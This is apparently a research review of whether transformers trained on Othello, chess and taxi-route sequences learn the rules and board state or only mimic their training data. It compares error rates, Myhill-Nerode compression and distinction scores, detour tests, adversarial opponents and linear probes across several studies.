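| Compare each illegal prediction with the board | Errors are mostly in rare positions | Errors repeat the same mistaken condition |

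The first test is the least decisive, because a network trained on random games might also have a lower top-1 rate simply because it has no favourite squares. Measuring the total probability on illegal moves as well would reduce this problem. The second test is practical because a strong Othello program could supply the games. To detect misread boards, a researcher could change one disc at a time and see whether the illegal prediction becomes legal. If one change were usually enough and matched the disc colours the network had computed, a misread board would be the better explanation.

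### What other training sets suggest

Baldwin provides the closest Othello test of biased play with the number of games held fixed. Baldwin trained a network with Othello-GPT's architecture, plus a token for passes, on each of two sets of 5 million games. In one set, both players chose at random among the legal moves. In the other, each game had a preferred corner, and players made the legal move that ranked closest to it 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise.

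| Training games | Illegal on held-out games of the same kind | Illegal on random games |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million random games | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 million corner-biased games | 0.2% | 1.4% |

On held-out games like those it had trained on, the biased network was as accurate as the other network, at least to one decimal place. Strong preferences among the players therefore need not raise the held-out error rate when there are plenty of training games. The championship model's 5.17% error rate was also measured on held-out games, so this result favours the view that the model was trained on too few games.

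On random games, the biased network made about seven times as many errors, and the ordinary held-out test did not reveal this. Some of what the network had learned evidently depended on the bias. But its 98.6% success rate is still far too high for a network that had learned little beyond a preference for one corner.

However, these players' bias is milder than that of experts. They move at random a fifth of the time, so in a position with ten legal moves they play each one with a probability of at least 2%. Experts may play some legal moves once in 10,000 such positions or never. The biased set is also about 45 times as large as the championship training set. A shortcut might be harder to unlearn when games are scarce, so bias and scarcity together could do more harm than either alone.

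Results from training on random games also suggest that dataset size matters. Li and colleagues report an error rate of 0.01% after training on 20 million games, while Baldwin reports 0.2%, roughly twenty times as high, after training on 5 million. The experiments also differ in the pass token and perhaps in training length, so dataset size may not explain the whole difference. But if the number of games still matters in the millions, a much higher error rate at 112,000 games would not be surprising.

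Evidence from chess supports the same conclusion. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) trained GPT-2 on records of human games and checked whether each piece in the games it generated moved as its type allows. Models trained on smaller collections made more errors. All the collections came from human games, so a switch from expert to random play cannot explain the difference. Balogh and Jelasity compare chess models trained on equal numbers of random and expert games.

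Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models (GPT-2, Bart, Mistral, LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and two versions of T5) on championship and synthetic Othello games. They measured error rates one and two moves ahead for training sets of several sizes. Their championship collection has 132,588 games, which leaves about 112,600 for training. One of their synthetic sets has 200,000, less than twice as many, so the two are much easier to compare than the training sets of Li and colleagues.

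This design separates the effects of dataset size and style of play, which the original experiment confounded. Comparing error rates for one kind of game at different dataset sizes shows the effect of having more games. Comparing the two kinds at similar dataset sizes shows the remaining difference that style of play could explain. The range of models is also relevant to the post author's first idea, that Othello-GPT was too small, because Mistral and LLaMA-2 have billions of parameters.

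Predicting two moves ahead is harder because the second move has to be legal on a board that the first has changed. If the championship model made errors independently at its rate of 5.17% per move, about 10% of its two-move predictions would contain an illegal move. A rate well above that would suggest that the model has trouble updating the position after its own move.

Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn to play Othello and recover the layout of the board. This makes it less likely that the choice of one small network explains Othello-GPT's success, but it does not establish what the models learn from expert games in particular. Even equal error rates on the two kinds of games would not rule out mimicry, because held-out championship games reflect the same playing habits as the training games.

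### Where the illegal predictions fall

If the championship model mimics edge and corner play, its illegal predictions should fall disproportionately on squares that experts like, at stages of the game when experts usually take them. No published work appears to have tested this directly by sorting the model's illegal predictions by type of square or phase of the game.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on the phase of the game. The researchers trained a GPT model on real games played to win and tested it on sequences of random legal moves. An appendix plots how often its predictions are legal against the number of moves played. In their main analysis, they study which earlier moves influence later ones by extracting the weights of the last attention layer, running statistical tests of independence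 between moves, and scoring how clearly the results define a causal structure. The model was more likely to predict a legal move when this score was high. This links illegal predictions to the network's internal workings, but it doesn't show whether those predictions were corners.

Yuan and Søgaard find that Bart and Llama-2 favour certain squares, but this doesn't establish an error rate for those squares, since a model can favour a square and still predict it only when it is legal. The 2020 chess experiment breaks errors down by piece. GPT-2 made 14 illegal pawn moves out of 51,408, or 0.03%, but had a considerably higher error rate with bishops. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* relates the difference to how often each piece appears in training and how many squares it can reach. Pawns account for about 30% of human moves and have few options.

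The same count would be easy to make for Othello. The championship validation set has about 28,000 games, so an error rate of 5.17% amounts to more than 80,000 illegal predictions. The useful figure is the share of corner predictions that are illegal, compared with the share for other squares at the same stage of the game. Counting only the illegal corner predictions would be misleading, because a model trained on expert games predicts corners often. If corners made up 10% of all its predictions and 10% of its illegal ones, it would be no worse at corners than elsewhere.

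Even that comparison would need a control, since some squares are harder than others. The legality of a move to a corner depends on only three lines, while a move to the middle of the board can depend on eight. The championship model might make fewer errors at corners than elsewhere and still predict corner moves too readily. Counting the same errors in a network trained on an equal number of random games would show how much of the pattern comes from the board's geometry and how much from expert play.

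## Evidence from different move orders that reach the same board

Error rates measure a network's predictions against the legal moves one position at a time. Another check is to compare its predictions for two games that reach the same position by different move orders. The flanking rule depends only on the discs on the board and whose turn it is, so a network that computes it should respond the same way to both games. In Li and colleagues' notation, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce the same board, on which White has two legal replies, C4 and E6. If a network treats E6 as legal after only one of these openings, its output depends on something that isn't in the rules.

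Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and ran it on the Othello-GPT models trained on championship and synthetic games. They also checked the reverse, whether the models respond differently to boards that allow different sequences of further moves.

### Othello as a finite automaton

A deterministic finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small one that tracks whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it. The strings "11" and "0" both leave the machine in the even state, so it processes any further input the same way after either string.

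Othello fits the same description on a much larger scale. A state is a board together with whose turn it is. Each legal move leads to another state, and an illegal move leads to a reject state that no later move can leave. Each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3⁶⁴ boards, a finite number but far too many to list.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem describes states purely in terms of what can follow them. Two move sequences s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if every continuation x is legal after both or illegal after both:

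```
s₁ ≡ s₂   if, for every x:   s₁x is legal  ⇔  s₂x is legal
```

According to the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the legal sequences exactly when they fall into a finite number of groups of equivalent sequences. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. For any two of its states, therefore, at least one continuation is legal from one but not the other. A tester can look for these differences in a network's predictions without examining its activations.

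Different boards can be the same state in this sense. Two finished games may end with different discs on the board, but neither allows another move, so they count as the same state under the theorem.

### A model that knows nothing about the board

A model that identified exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence would also get every longer continuation right, because a continuation is legal when each of its moves is legal in turn. But a model can be almost perfect at predicting next moves and still have learned nothing about the board. Vafa and colleagues show this with a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only rule is that a player cannot use a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

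Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the players have done. On any board with no full column, all seven of its predictions are legal. If each column holds up to 1,000 discs, it can contain any number from 0 to 1,000, and the share of states with no full column is

```
(1000 / 1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993
```

The model therefore predicts a valid move in over 99% of states. With the usual six rows, the share would be (6/7)⁷, or 34%, so the high score comes entirely from the height of the grid.

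Its ignorance shows up only in longer continuations. Suppose column 3 holds 997 discs on one board and 998 on another, and the other columns are nearly empty. Both boards allow the same next move, and the one after that. But three more discs in column 3 are legal only on the first board. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the Myhill-Nerode interior. The boundary consists of the continuations that separate the states at their very last move:

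```
interior(q₁, q₂) = continuations legal from both q₁ and q₂
boundary(q₁, q₂) = continuations a₁…aₖ legal from q₁ but not from q₂,
                   with a₁…aⱼ legal from both for every j < k
```

The continuation 3, 3, 3 is in the boundary between these two boards. Vafa and colleagues draw a pair of Connect-4 boards for which the shortest continuation in the boundary has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards. A network could predict next moves well while treating boards like these as the same. The same group later examined this possibility in a test of inductive bias.

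### Compression and distinction

To compare a model with the rules, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above a threshold of 0.01. They then define the model's boundary in the same way as the boundary under the rules, with "accepted" in place of "legal".

Let s₁ and s₂ be games that reach the states q₁ and q₂. Write B for the true boundary and Bₘ for the model's, C(q) for the continuations that are legal from q, and A(s) for those that the model accepts after s. The two basic measures are

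```
boundary recall    = |B ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |B|
boundary precision = |Bₘ ∩ (C(q₁) \ C(q₂))| / |Bₘ|
```

where the bars count continuations and the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's own differences that are real. Here is an invented example in which all the differences are single moves:

| Move | Legal on first board | Legal on second board | Model accepts after s₁ | Model accepts after s₂ |
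|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| g4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| c3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| f6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| h5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The true boundary contains a1, g4 and c3, and the model's boundary contains a1, g4, f6 and h5. Only a1 and g4 are in both, so the model's recall is 2/3 of the real differences and its precision is 2/4 of the differences it produces.

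The distinction scores are recall and precision, averaged over pairs of different boards. The compression score uses two games that reach the same board. The true boundary between them is empty and recall is undefined, so the score is precision alone. It is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both games and 0 if the accepted continuations differ at all.

The test needs to measure both compression and distinction because a model can do well on one and fail the other. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board makes the same predictions in every position, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is 0. A network that treated every sequence of moves as unique could distinguish different boards and still fail on compression.

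For Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two of the games had reached. They sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after one game, and the model passed only if it also gave every move in them a probability above 0.01 after another game that reached the same board. To test distinction, they paired different boards from the same point in the game and estimated the two boundaries from 30 random legal continuations and 30 sampled from the model.

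### Scores for the championship and synthetic models

Vafa and colleagues used the networks that Li and colleagues had trained and drew 1,000 samples for each test. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.14 ± 0.01 |
| Championship model | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.27 ± 0.01 |
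| Synthetic model | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| True rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model comes close to the true rules on all three measures. The championship model fails almost every compression test and reproduces only about a quarter of the real differences between boards. Vafa and colleagues write that the two models perform similarly on existing tests, but their top-1 error rates differ by a factor of about 500.

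The synthetic model's compression score rules out some kinds of mimicry that its error rate could not. A network that relied on what usually follows the last three or four moves would respond differently to the sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5, because their last moves differ. The synthetic model evidently doesn't rely much on such patterns, at least on the boards in the test. Most of these boards must come from the opening, since random games diverge quickly and rarely reach the same board later.

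Other shortcuts would pass the compression test. For example, the shortcut "late in the game, if b1 is taken, predict a1" would give the same prediction after any two games that reach the same board, because the same squares are filled. The distinction test can expose this shortcut, but less directly than comparing two positions that differ in one disc, because randomly paired boards usually differ in which squares are occupied as well as in disc colours.

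### Good taste and the 1% threshold

The fixed threshold makes the championship model's scores harder to interpret. A model that had learned the rules perfectly and also imitated expert preferences would lose points on all three measures.

The two openings that lead to the same board show how this could affect compression. The board is symmetric about the diagonal through C6, D5 and E4, and reflecting it swaps C5 with D6 and C4 with E6, so each opening is the mirror image of the other. As an invented example, suppose that 99.5% of experts reply C4 after C5, C6, D6 and the rest reply E6, with the proportions reversed after D6, C6, C5. A model that predicted these experts perfectly would give the less common reply a probability of 0.005 in each case. At a threshold of 0.01, it would accept only C4 after the first opening and only E6 after the second. It would therefore fail the compression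 test even though it gave illegal moves no probability.

Recall also suffers because Vafa and colleagues estimate the true boundary from random legal continuations, which contain many moves that experts avoid. If an expert-trained model gave only half the legal moves a probability above 1%, it would accept a random one-move continuation half the time and a two-move continuation a quarter of the time. Expert preferences alone could therefore produce a recall near the championship model's 0.27, although nobody has measured how much of the shortfall they explain.

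The test is much easier to interpret for the synthetic model, because under random play the best prediction for every legal move is well above the threshold.

A few failures can also lower the compression score sharply. From an early position, 30 continuations of about 50 moves each involve some 1,500 comparisons. If a model fell below the threshold on one move in 1,000, and these failures were independent, it would pass only 22% of the tests. At one move in 100, it would almost never pass. A model can therefore score 0.00 even if its predictions after the two openings mostly agree. By the same reasoning, the synthetic model's score of 0.98 implies only about one failure in 74,000 moves.

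More recent work uses graded scores. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) keeps the 1% threshold but counts the fraction of continuations that a model accepts after both sequences. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, instead measure how far the model's probabilities differ after two sequences. Either approach would better show how badly the championship model fails.

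### Checks on the threshold

Vafa and colleagues tested other thresholds on models they had trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Here the state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. One model was trained on shortest routes, which are comparable to expert games because they leave out most legal turns. Another was trained on random walks. At least 99% of each model's next-turn predictions were valid.

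| Threshold | Shortest routes, compression | Shortest routes, distinction recall | Random walks, compression | Random walks, distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |

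Compression depends heavily on the threshold. For the shortest-route model, it rises from 0.10 to 0.70 as the threshold falls from 0.01 to 0.000001. Part of this rise is a side effect, because a model that accepts nearly everything rarely distinguishes between sequences. The random-walk model's recall collapses at the lowest threshold for the same reason.

None of these thresholds brought all the shortest-route model's scores close to 1, and its distinction precision stayed between 0.29 and 0.38. If the model had learned the streets and only given long detours low probability, some lower threshold should have separated its rare legal turns from illegal ones and raised all the scores. Vafa and colleagues also tried accepting only a model's k most probable turns, or the smallest set of turns whose probabilities add up to a fixed total, and reached the same conclusion.

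These checks make it unlikely that preferences explain the shortest-route model's failures, but they all used taxi data. A lower threshold could raise the championship model's compression score of 0.00, and might also raise its other scores.

### Games with some of the moves replaced

The detour test avoids the threshold altogether. Vafa and colleagues let each model generate a game by always choosing its most probable move. At each turn there was a fixed chance that they would replace this move with another legal one, and the model then had to continue from the new position. In one version they chose the replacement at random. In the other, which they call adversarial, they chose the legal move that the model considered least probable. The scores give the share of games in which all the moves were legal:

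| Detour rate | Championship model, random | Championship model, adversarial | Synthetic model, random | Synthetic model, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
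| 50% | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |

A preference for moves that experts like cannot explain the championship model's results here. The score depends only on whether the model's top move is legal, so never choosing the legal moves that experts dislike would not lower it. A model that computed the legal moves and then picked the best one would score 1.00 at every detour rate.

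Even rare detours cause the championship model to fail in many games. At a rate of 1%, about 55% of 60-move games contain no detour, and the 0% row suggests that the model completes these without an error. If so, its overall rate of 0.66 means that it completes only about a quarter of the games with a detour, though most of those contain just one.

A model that always chooses its most probable move will play the same game every time it starts from the same position. If all the games without detours began from the opening board, the perfect score of 1.00 describes a single game. Still, the championship model makes about three illegal predictions in a full held-out human game, so it seems to be more reliable on its own preferred line than on the varied lines that people play.

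Vafa and colleagues write that the championship model "fails immediately" once they introduce detours. This describes whole games fairly but is misleading about individual moves. At a detour rate of 10%, the model chooses about 54 of the 60 moves itself. An independent error rate of 5.4% on those moves would leave 5% of games fully legal, the same share as in the random version of the test. The model's error rate on held-out expert games is almost the same, at 5.17%, so detours at this rate make its predictions about as unreliable as they are in ordinary human games.

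Higher detour rates seem to make individual moves harder. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 10% when the researchers replace a quarter of the moves and 14% when they replace half. Both estimates are rough. The standard errors suggest about 100 games for each score, so a score of 0.01 means roughly one legal game. But a model that still chooses a legal move around 86% of the time has learned something that carries over to unfamiliar positions, even if it is much less reliable than applying the rules. Balogh and Jelasity later used adversarial detours and their own attacks on chess models.

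### What the tests leave open about the training data

The detour results could mean that the championship model learned expert habits that fail after unusual moves, or that it saw too few games to apply the flanking rule reliably in unusual positions. Vafa and colleagues tested only the two original networks, whose training sets differ in size, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

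The taxi models provide indirect evidence that the amount of data is not the whole explanation. A third model was trained on shortest routes through simulated traffic, which varied the best route between the same two points.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Parameters | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89.3 million | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.20 ± 0.01 |
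| Shortest with simulated traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Training a much larger network on ten times as many routes made little difference when the routes were still close to the shortest. The random-walk model did far better with a network of the same size. It was trained on three times as many routes as the traffic model, but for one pass instead of five, so it processed about 4.7 billion tokens in total, compared with about 8.4 billion for the traffic model. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain the traffic model's poor scores, although it did have fewer distinct routes.

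The training method also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a network trained on the same random walks with a different objective, though it uses a slightly different version of the measure.

If Othello behaves the same way, millions more expert games might not bring the championship model up to the synthetic model's level. Baldwin's corner-biased network is a reason to doubt this, because at its error rate on random games, it would get through about 43% of full games without predicting an illegal move. However, the random moves mixed into its training games gave it far more practice with bad moves than expert games provide.

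The missing control, a network trained on about 112,000 random games, would help here too. If it also completed only about 1% of its games at a detour rate of 25%, the small training set would be enough to explain the championship model's failures.

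## Evidence from chess positions unlike the training games

Online servers have stored many millions of human chess games, enough to train one network on human play and another on a similar number of random games. Othello-GPT's two training sets do not allow this comparison, because the championship collection holds only about 140,000 games. Balogh and Jelasity made the comparison in chess by training 24 models, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives.

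To predict a legal chess move from a list of earlier moves, a network has to work out where the pieces stand and then find a move that the rules allow. Each type of piece moves in its own way, and no move may leave the player's own king open to capture. Balogh and Jelasity's models have to do both tasks. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks only to work out the position. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, gave their network the position and asked only for a move.

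### Random and human games in similar numbers

Balogh and Jelasity write each move as a starting square and a destination square, so a pawn's advance from e2 to e4 becomes the two tokens e2 and e4. Their models are transformers with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. They discarded games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move, and trained every model for three passes through its games. With ordinary next-move training, the models predicted legal moves in held-out games of their own kind at these rates:

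| Training games | Number of games | Total moves | Legal moves on held-out games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500,000 | 48 million | 96.34% |
| High-quality human games (Millionbase) | 500,000 | 37 million | 96.40% |
| Random | 2 million | 194 million | 99.14% |
| Stockfish against other programs | 7.9 million | 642 million | 99.77% |
| Random | 10 million | 969 million | 99.86% |
| Human games from the server Lichess | 16.2 million | 1,138 million | 99.85% |

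Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human. The other training objectives gave similar figures, from 94.65% to 96.71% for the two small sets and from 99.75% to 99.98% for the three largest.

This score depends heavily on the number of training games, but at 500,000 games the style of play makes almost no difference to it. This supports the view that Othello-GPT's championship model has a 5.17% error rate mostly because it was trained on too few games. A chess network trained on 500,000 random games is wrong nearly 4% of the time, even though those games contain no strategy.

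The evidence is indirect, since chess is a different game and each model was tested only on games like its own.

### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity test whether the models are sound. A model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that doesn't end the game. A single illegal choice proves that a model is unsound, but there are far too many sequences to prove soundness by testing them all. Searching for failures is more informative than sampling sequences at random, because it can find rare failures.

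In each test game, the model plays Black and always makes its most probable move, while an opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. The game starts from one of 1,000 short openings in the model's training set. The opponent succeeds if the model ever replies illegally, which includes declaring the game over too early.

The strongest opponent looks one move ahead. For each legal move available to White, it obtains the model's probabilities for Black's reply and notes the highest probability on any illegal reply. It then plays the move for which this number is largest. With s for the game so far and M for the model's probabilities, the rule is:

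```
score of White's move a = max M(b | s, a)   over all illegal replies b
```

Suppose the opponent, playing White, has three legal moves. The highest probability the model gives to any illegal reply is 0.02 after the first move, 0.31 after the second and 0.08 after the third, so the opponent plays the second. If the model still replies legally, the opponent repeats the search from the new position.

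None of the 24 models is sound. This opponent succeeds in 97.2% of games against the next-move model trained on 10 million random games, taking an average of about 52 moves beyond the opening. If the model made independent errors at its held-out rate of 0.14%, its 26 or so replies would include an illegal one in only 3.6% of games. A model can therefore be very accurate on average and still have weaknesses that a simple search finds in nearly every game.

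Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that plays the legal move the model considers least probable, as the adversarial detours for Othello-GPT did. This opponent succeeded against the same model in 51.6% of games, less often than one that moves at random (67.3%). Othello-GPT's synthetic model kept at least 96% of its games legal through adversarial detours, but the chess result suggests that detours are a weak test. Balogh and Jelasity did not run their strongest attack on Othello-GPT, so its soundness in this stricter sense is untested.

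The 97.2% also includes two different kinds of failure. The model made an illegal move in 44.5% of the games and wrongly declared the game over in 50.2%. To recognise checkmate or stalemate, a network has to determine that no legal reply exists, which is harder than finding one legal move.

The random training games may have made false endings more likely. Random chess games are usually long, and those that Walker and Lyons generated lasted 328 moves on average. Balogh and Jelasity kept only games that ended within 150 moves, so sudden endings are more common in their training set than in ordinary random play.

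### Familiar openings and random ones

The same attack succeeds in only about 39% of games against the model trained on 16 million human games. This is the reverse of the Othello results, where the model trained on random games was far more reliable after unusual moves.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the human-trained model seems sounder because its own moves keep leading back to familiar play. It predicts good moves as well as legal ones, so it puts most of its probability on a few options and seldom steers a game somewhere strange. To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones that do not occur in the training set. The table gives the share of games in which each opponent drew an illegal reply from the human-trained model:

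| How White chooses moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for illegal replies | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Model's least probable legal move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Model's most probable legal move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

The values in the first three rows rise steeply, as Balogh and Jelasity's explanation predicts. Sixty random moves more than double the strongest attack's success and increase the random opponent's almost fivefold. What the model learned from human games evidently only partly carries over to positions human players would not reach.

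The last row is an exception. When the model in effect chooses both players' moves, with White's illegal choices corrected, it fails more often after a familiar opening than after 20 random moves. Most of these failures are false endings (21.2% of games, compared with 3.0% for illegal moves). About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns after a blunder. The record doesn't mark the resignation, so the game just ends. A model that predicts an ending in such a position is imitating its training games, and Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it has overfitted to this feature of the data. This is probably the clearest case of mimicry in their results, although the model is imitating when players stop rather than which moves they prefer.

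The tendency towards familiar play can explain why the human-trained model looks better than it is, but not why the models are unsound. The model trained on 10 million random games had no expert habits to imitate, yet it fails in 97.2% of games from openings in its own training set.

The two models also play games of different lengths. Against a random opponent, games last about 50 moves beyond the opening for the human-trained model and 107 for the random-trained one. A model that has learned good moves can checkmate a random player, which ends the game and with it the chance of an illegal reply. Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown of failures makes it possible to adjust roughly for this by dividing the share of games lost to illegal moves by the model's average number of replies:

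| Training games | Games with an illegal move | Model's replies per game | Illegal moves per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 60.9% | 40 | 1.5% |
| 500,000 human | 72.4% | 33 | 2.2% |
| 10 million random | 9.3% | 53 | 0.17% |
| 16 million human | 4.9% | 25 | 0.19% |

With 500,000 training games, the human-trained model makes about 40% more illegal moves per reply than the random-trained one, though their held-out scores were the same. A random opponent leads the human-trained model into positions unlike those in its training games, so one would expect this gap if part of what it learned depends on human habits. But the gap is small compared with the effect of more training games, and the two rates are almost equal with more than 10 million games.

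These estimates exclude false endings and some failures that the breakdown leaves unclassified, and they apply only to the random opponent. The strongest attack finds weaknesses that random moves miss. A variant that maximises the total probability of illegal replies, instead of the probability of the most likely one, succeeds in 48.1% of games against the human-trained model, compared with about 39% for the original attack. A better search might succeed more often than either.

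Balogh and Jelasity did not test the random-trained model after human openings, so failure rates may be higher after random openings partly because those positions are harder for any model. A random opening of 60 moves also brings the game closer to the 150-move limit on training games, beyond which the models become unreliable.

Models trained on random games mostly make illegal king moves, while models trained on the large human and Stockfish sets mostly make illegal pawn moves. This difference could reflect habits such as advancing a particular pawn at a particular stage, but the counts do not adjust for how often each model tries to move each piece.

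### Training on every legal move

To remove the players' preferences, Balogh and Jelasity also trained models on the full set of legal moves in each position. Each move consists of two tokens. The target for the first token gives equal probability to every square with a piece that can legally move, and the target for the second gives equal probability to every legal destination of the chosen piece.

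The full-legal-set target differs somewhat from random play. If a player's only legal moves are 20 with a queen and one with a pawn, the probability of moving the queen is 20/21 under random play, while the target gives each piece a probability of 1/2.

On the Lichess games, the new objective raises the share of legal moves in held-out games from 99.85% to 99.98%, which reduces errors to about one-seventh. On 10 million random games it makes no real difference (99.86% and 99.85%), as expected, because the players had no preferences to remove.

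Against opponents, the result depends on the measure. The Lichess model makes an illegal reply in 91.4% of games against a random opponent after full-legal-set training, compared with 10.7% after next-move training. But the games also last 132 moves beyond the opening instead of 50. Balogh and Jelasity count the longer games in favour of the new objective, which they describe as a more explicit way to learn the rules. Some of the extra length may only mean that a model with no preference for good moves cannot beat a random opponent. Dividing illegal moves by replies, as before, gives 0.23% for the full-legal-set model and 0.19% for the next-move model. In the Stockfish games, the full-legal-set model has the lower rate, at 0.28% compared with 0.47%. The objective may help, but these figures don't show a large or consistent gain outside the held-out games.

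It also requires working out every legal move in every training position. Even a perfect result would therefore show only what a network can learn from lists of legal moves, which contain far more information than game records do.

### Games longer than any in training

Most of the failures in that 91.4% seem to have a different cause. Illegal moves account for 15.1% of games and false endings for 1.6%, which leaves about 75% unclassified. The average game, at 132 moves plus the opening, also ends close to the 150-move limit. Balogh and Jelasity report that many models suddenly become extremely unreliable beyond this length, especially those trained on large datasets with the full-legal-set objective.

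They infer that the models do not use an internal board representation that is independent of game length. The rules of chess do not change at move 151, so a model that applied them to the current board would not fail there.

However, the design of these transformers could also explain the failure. They add a learned list of numbers to each token to mark its place in the sequence, and the lists for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. A network could compute the board correctly up to move 150 and then fail because these untrained numbers disrupt its calculations.

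To test whether the results depended on the architecture, Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models with LLaMA, which encodes places in the sequence by rotating activations instead of adding learned vectors. Some of these models predict legal moves beyond move 150, which suggests that the encoding causes part of the collapse. They still perform best at the game lengths seen in training, and they are less sound overall. The strongest attack succeeds in 65.9% of games against the LLaMA model trained on Lichess games from familiar openings, compared with about 39% for the original design.

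### Board probes and move predictions

A network might represent the board correctly but not use that representation when it predicts a move. To investigate this, Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes, which use weighted sums of the last layer's activations to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 black and white piece types. In some models, they trained the probe and the move predictor together, hoping that learning to classify the squares would improve the predicted moves.

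Joint training made the probes almost perfect but did not make the models much sounder. On 10 million random games, it raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to 100% (rounded). The strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without joint training.

Balogh and Jelasity then used the probe to play White, choosing the moves that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the model based its replies on that reading, these moves should lead to many illegal replies. The attack produced an illegal move in only 54.1% of games against the random-trained model and about 6% against the human-trained one. Against the human-trained model, only 19.3% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe reported. In the other cases, the model predicted an illegal move even though its last layer contained enough information to show that the move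 was illegal.

They also measured how the board reading and the next-move prediction depend on the last layer. For each output, the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase the error fastest. The two gradients are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means exactly perpendicular. A small change in the direction that worsens the board reading fastest therefore has little effect on the move prediction.

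Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted boards have no causal role in next-token prediction in most of the models, but the tests do not establish this. Directions in a space of 768 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so a small angle between the gradients would have been surprising even if the model used the board. More importantly, the last layer comes after nearly all of the computation. The network could use the board in earlier layers to find its move, then carry the information forward without using it again. The experiments that edit Othello-GPT's internal board intervene before the last layer, where a change can still affect later steps.

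### Rebuilding the board from human games

Walker and Lyons use networks that receive the moves of a game and output the complete position after each one, rather than choosing a move. The position consists of 75 labels: the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, which special moves remain available, and two counters, one of which records the current move number. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right.

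They trained the networks on about 10 million human games from Lichess and tested them on new human games and on random ones. They compared a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), which keep a running summary of the game and update it after every move. The largest versions have between 35 and 43 million parameters. Their exact-state accuracy was:

| Network | Human games | Random games of equal length | Full-length random games |
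|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
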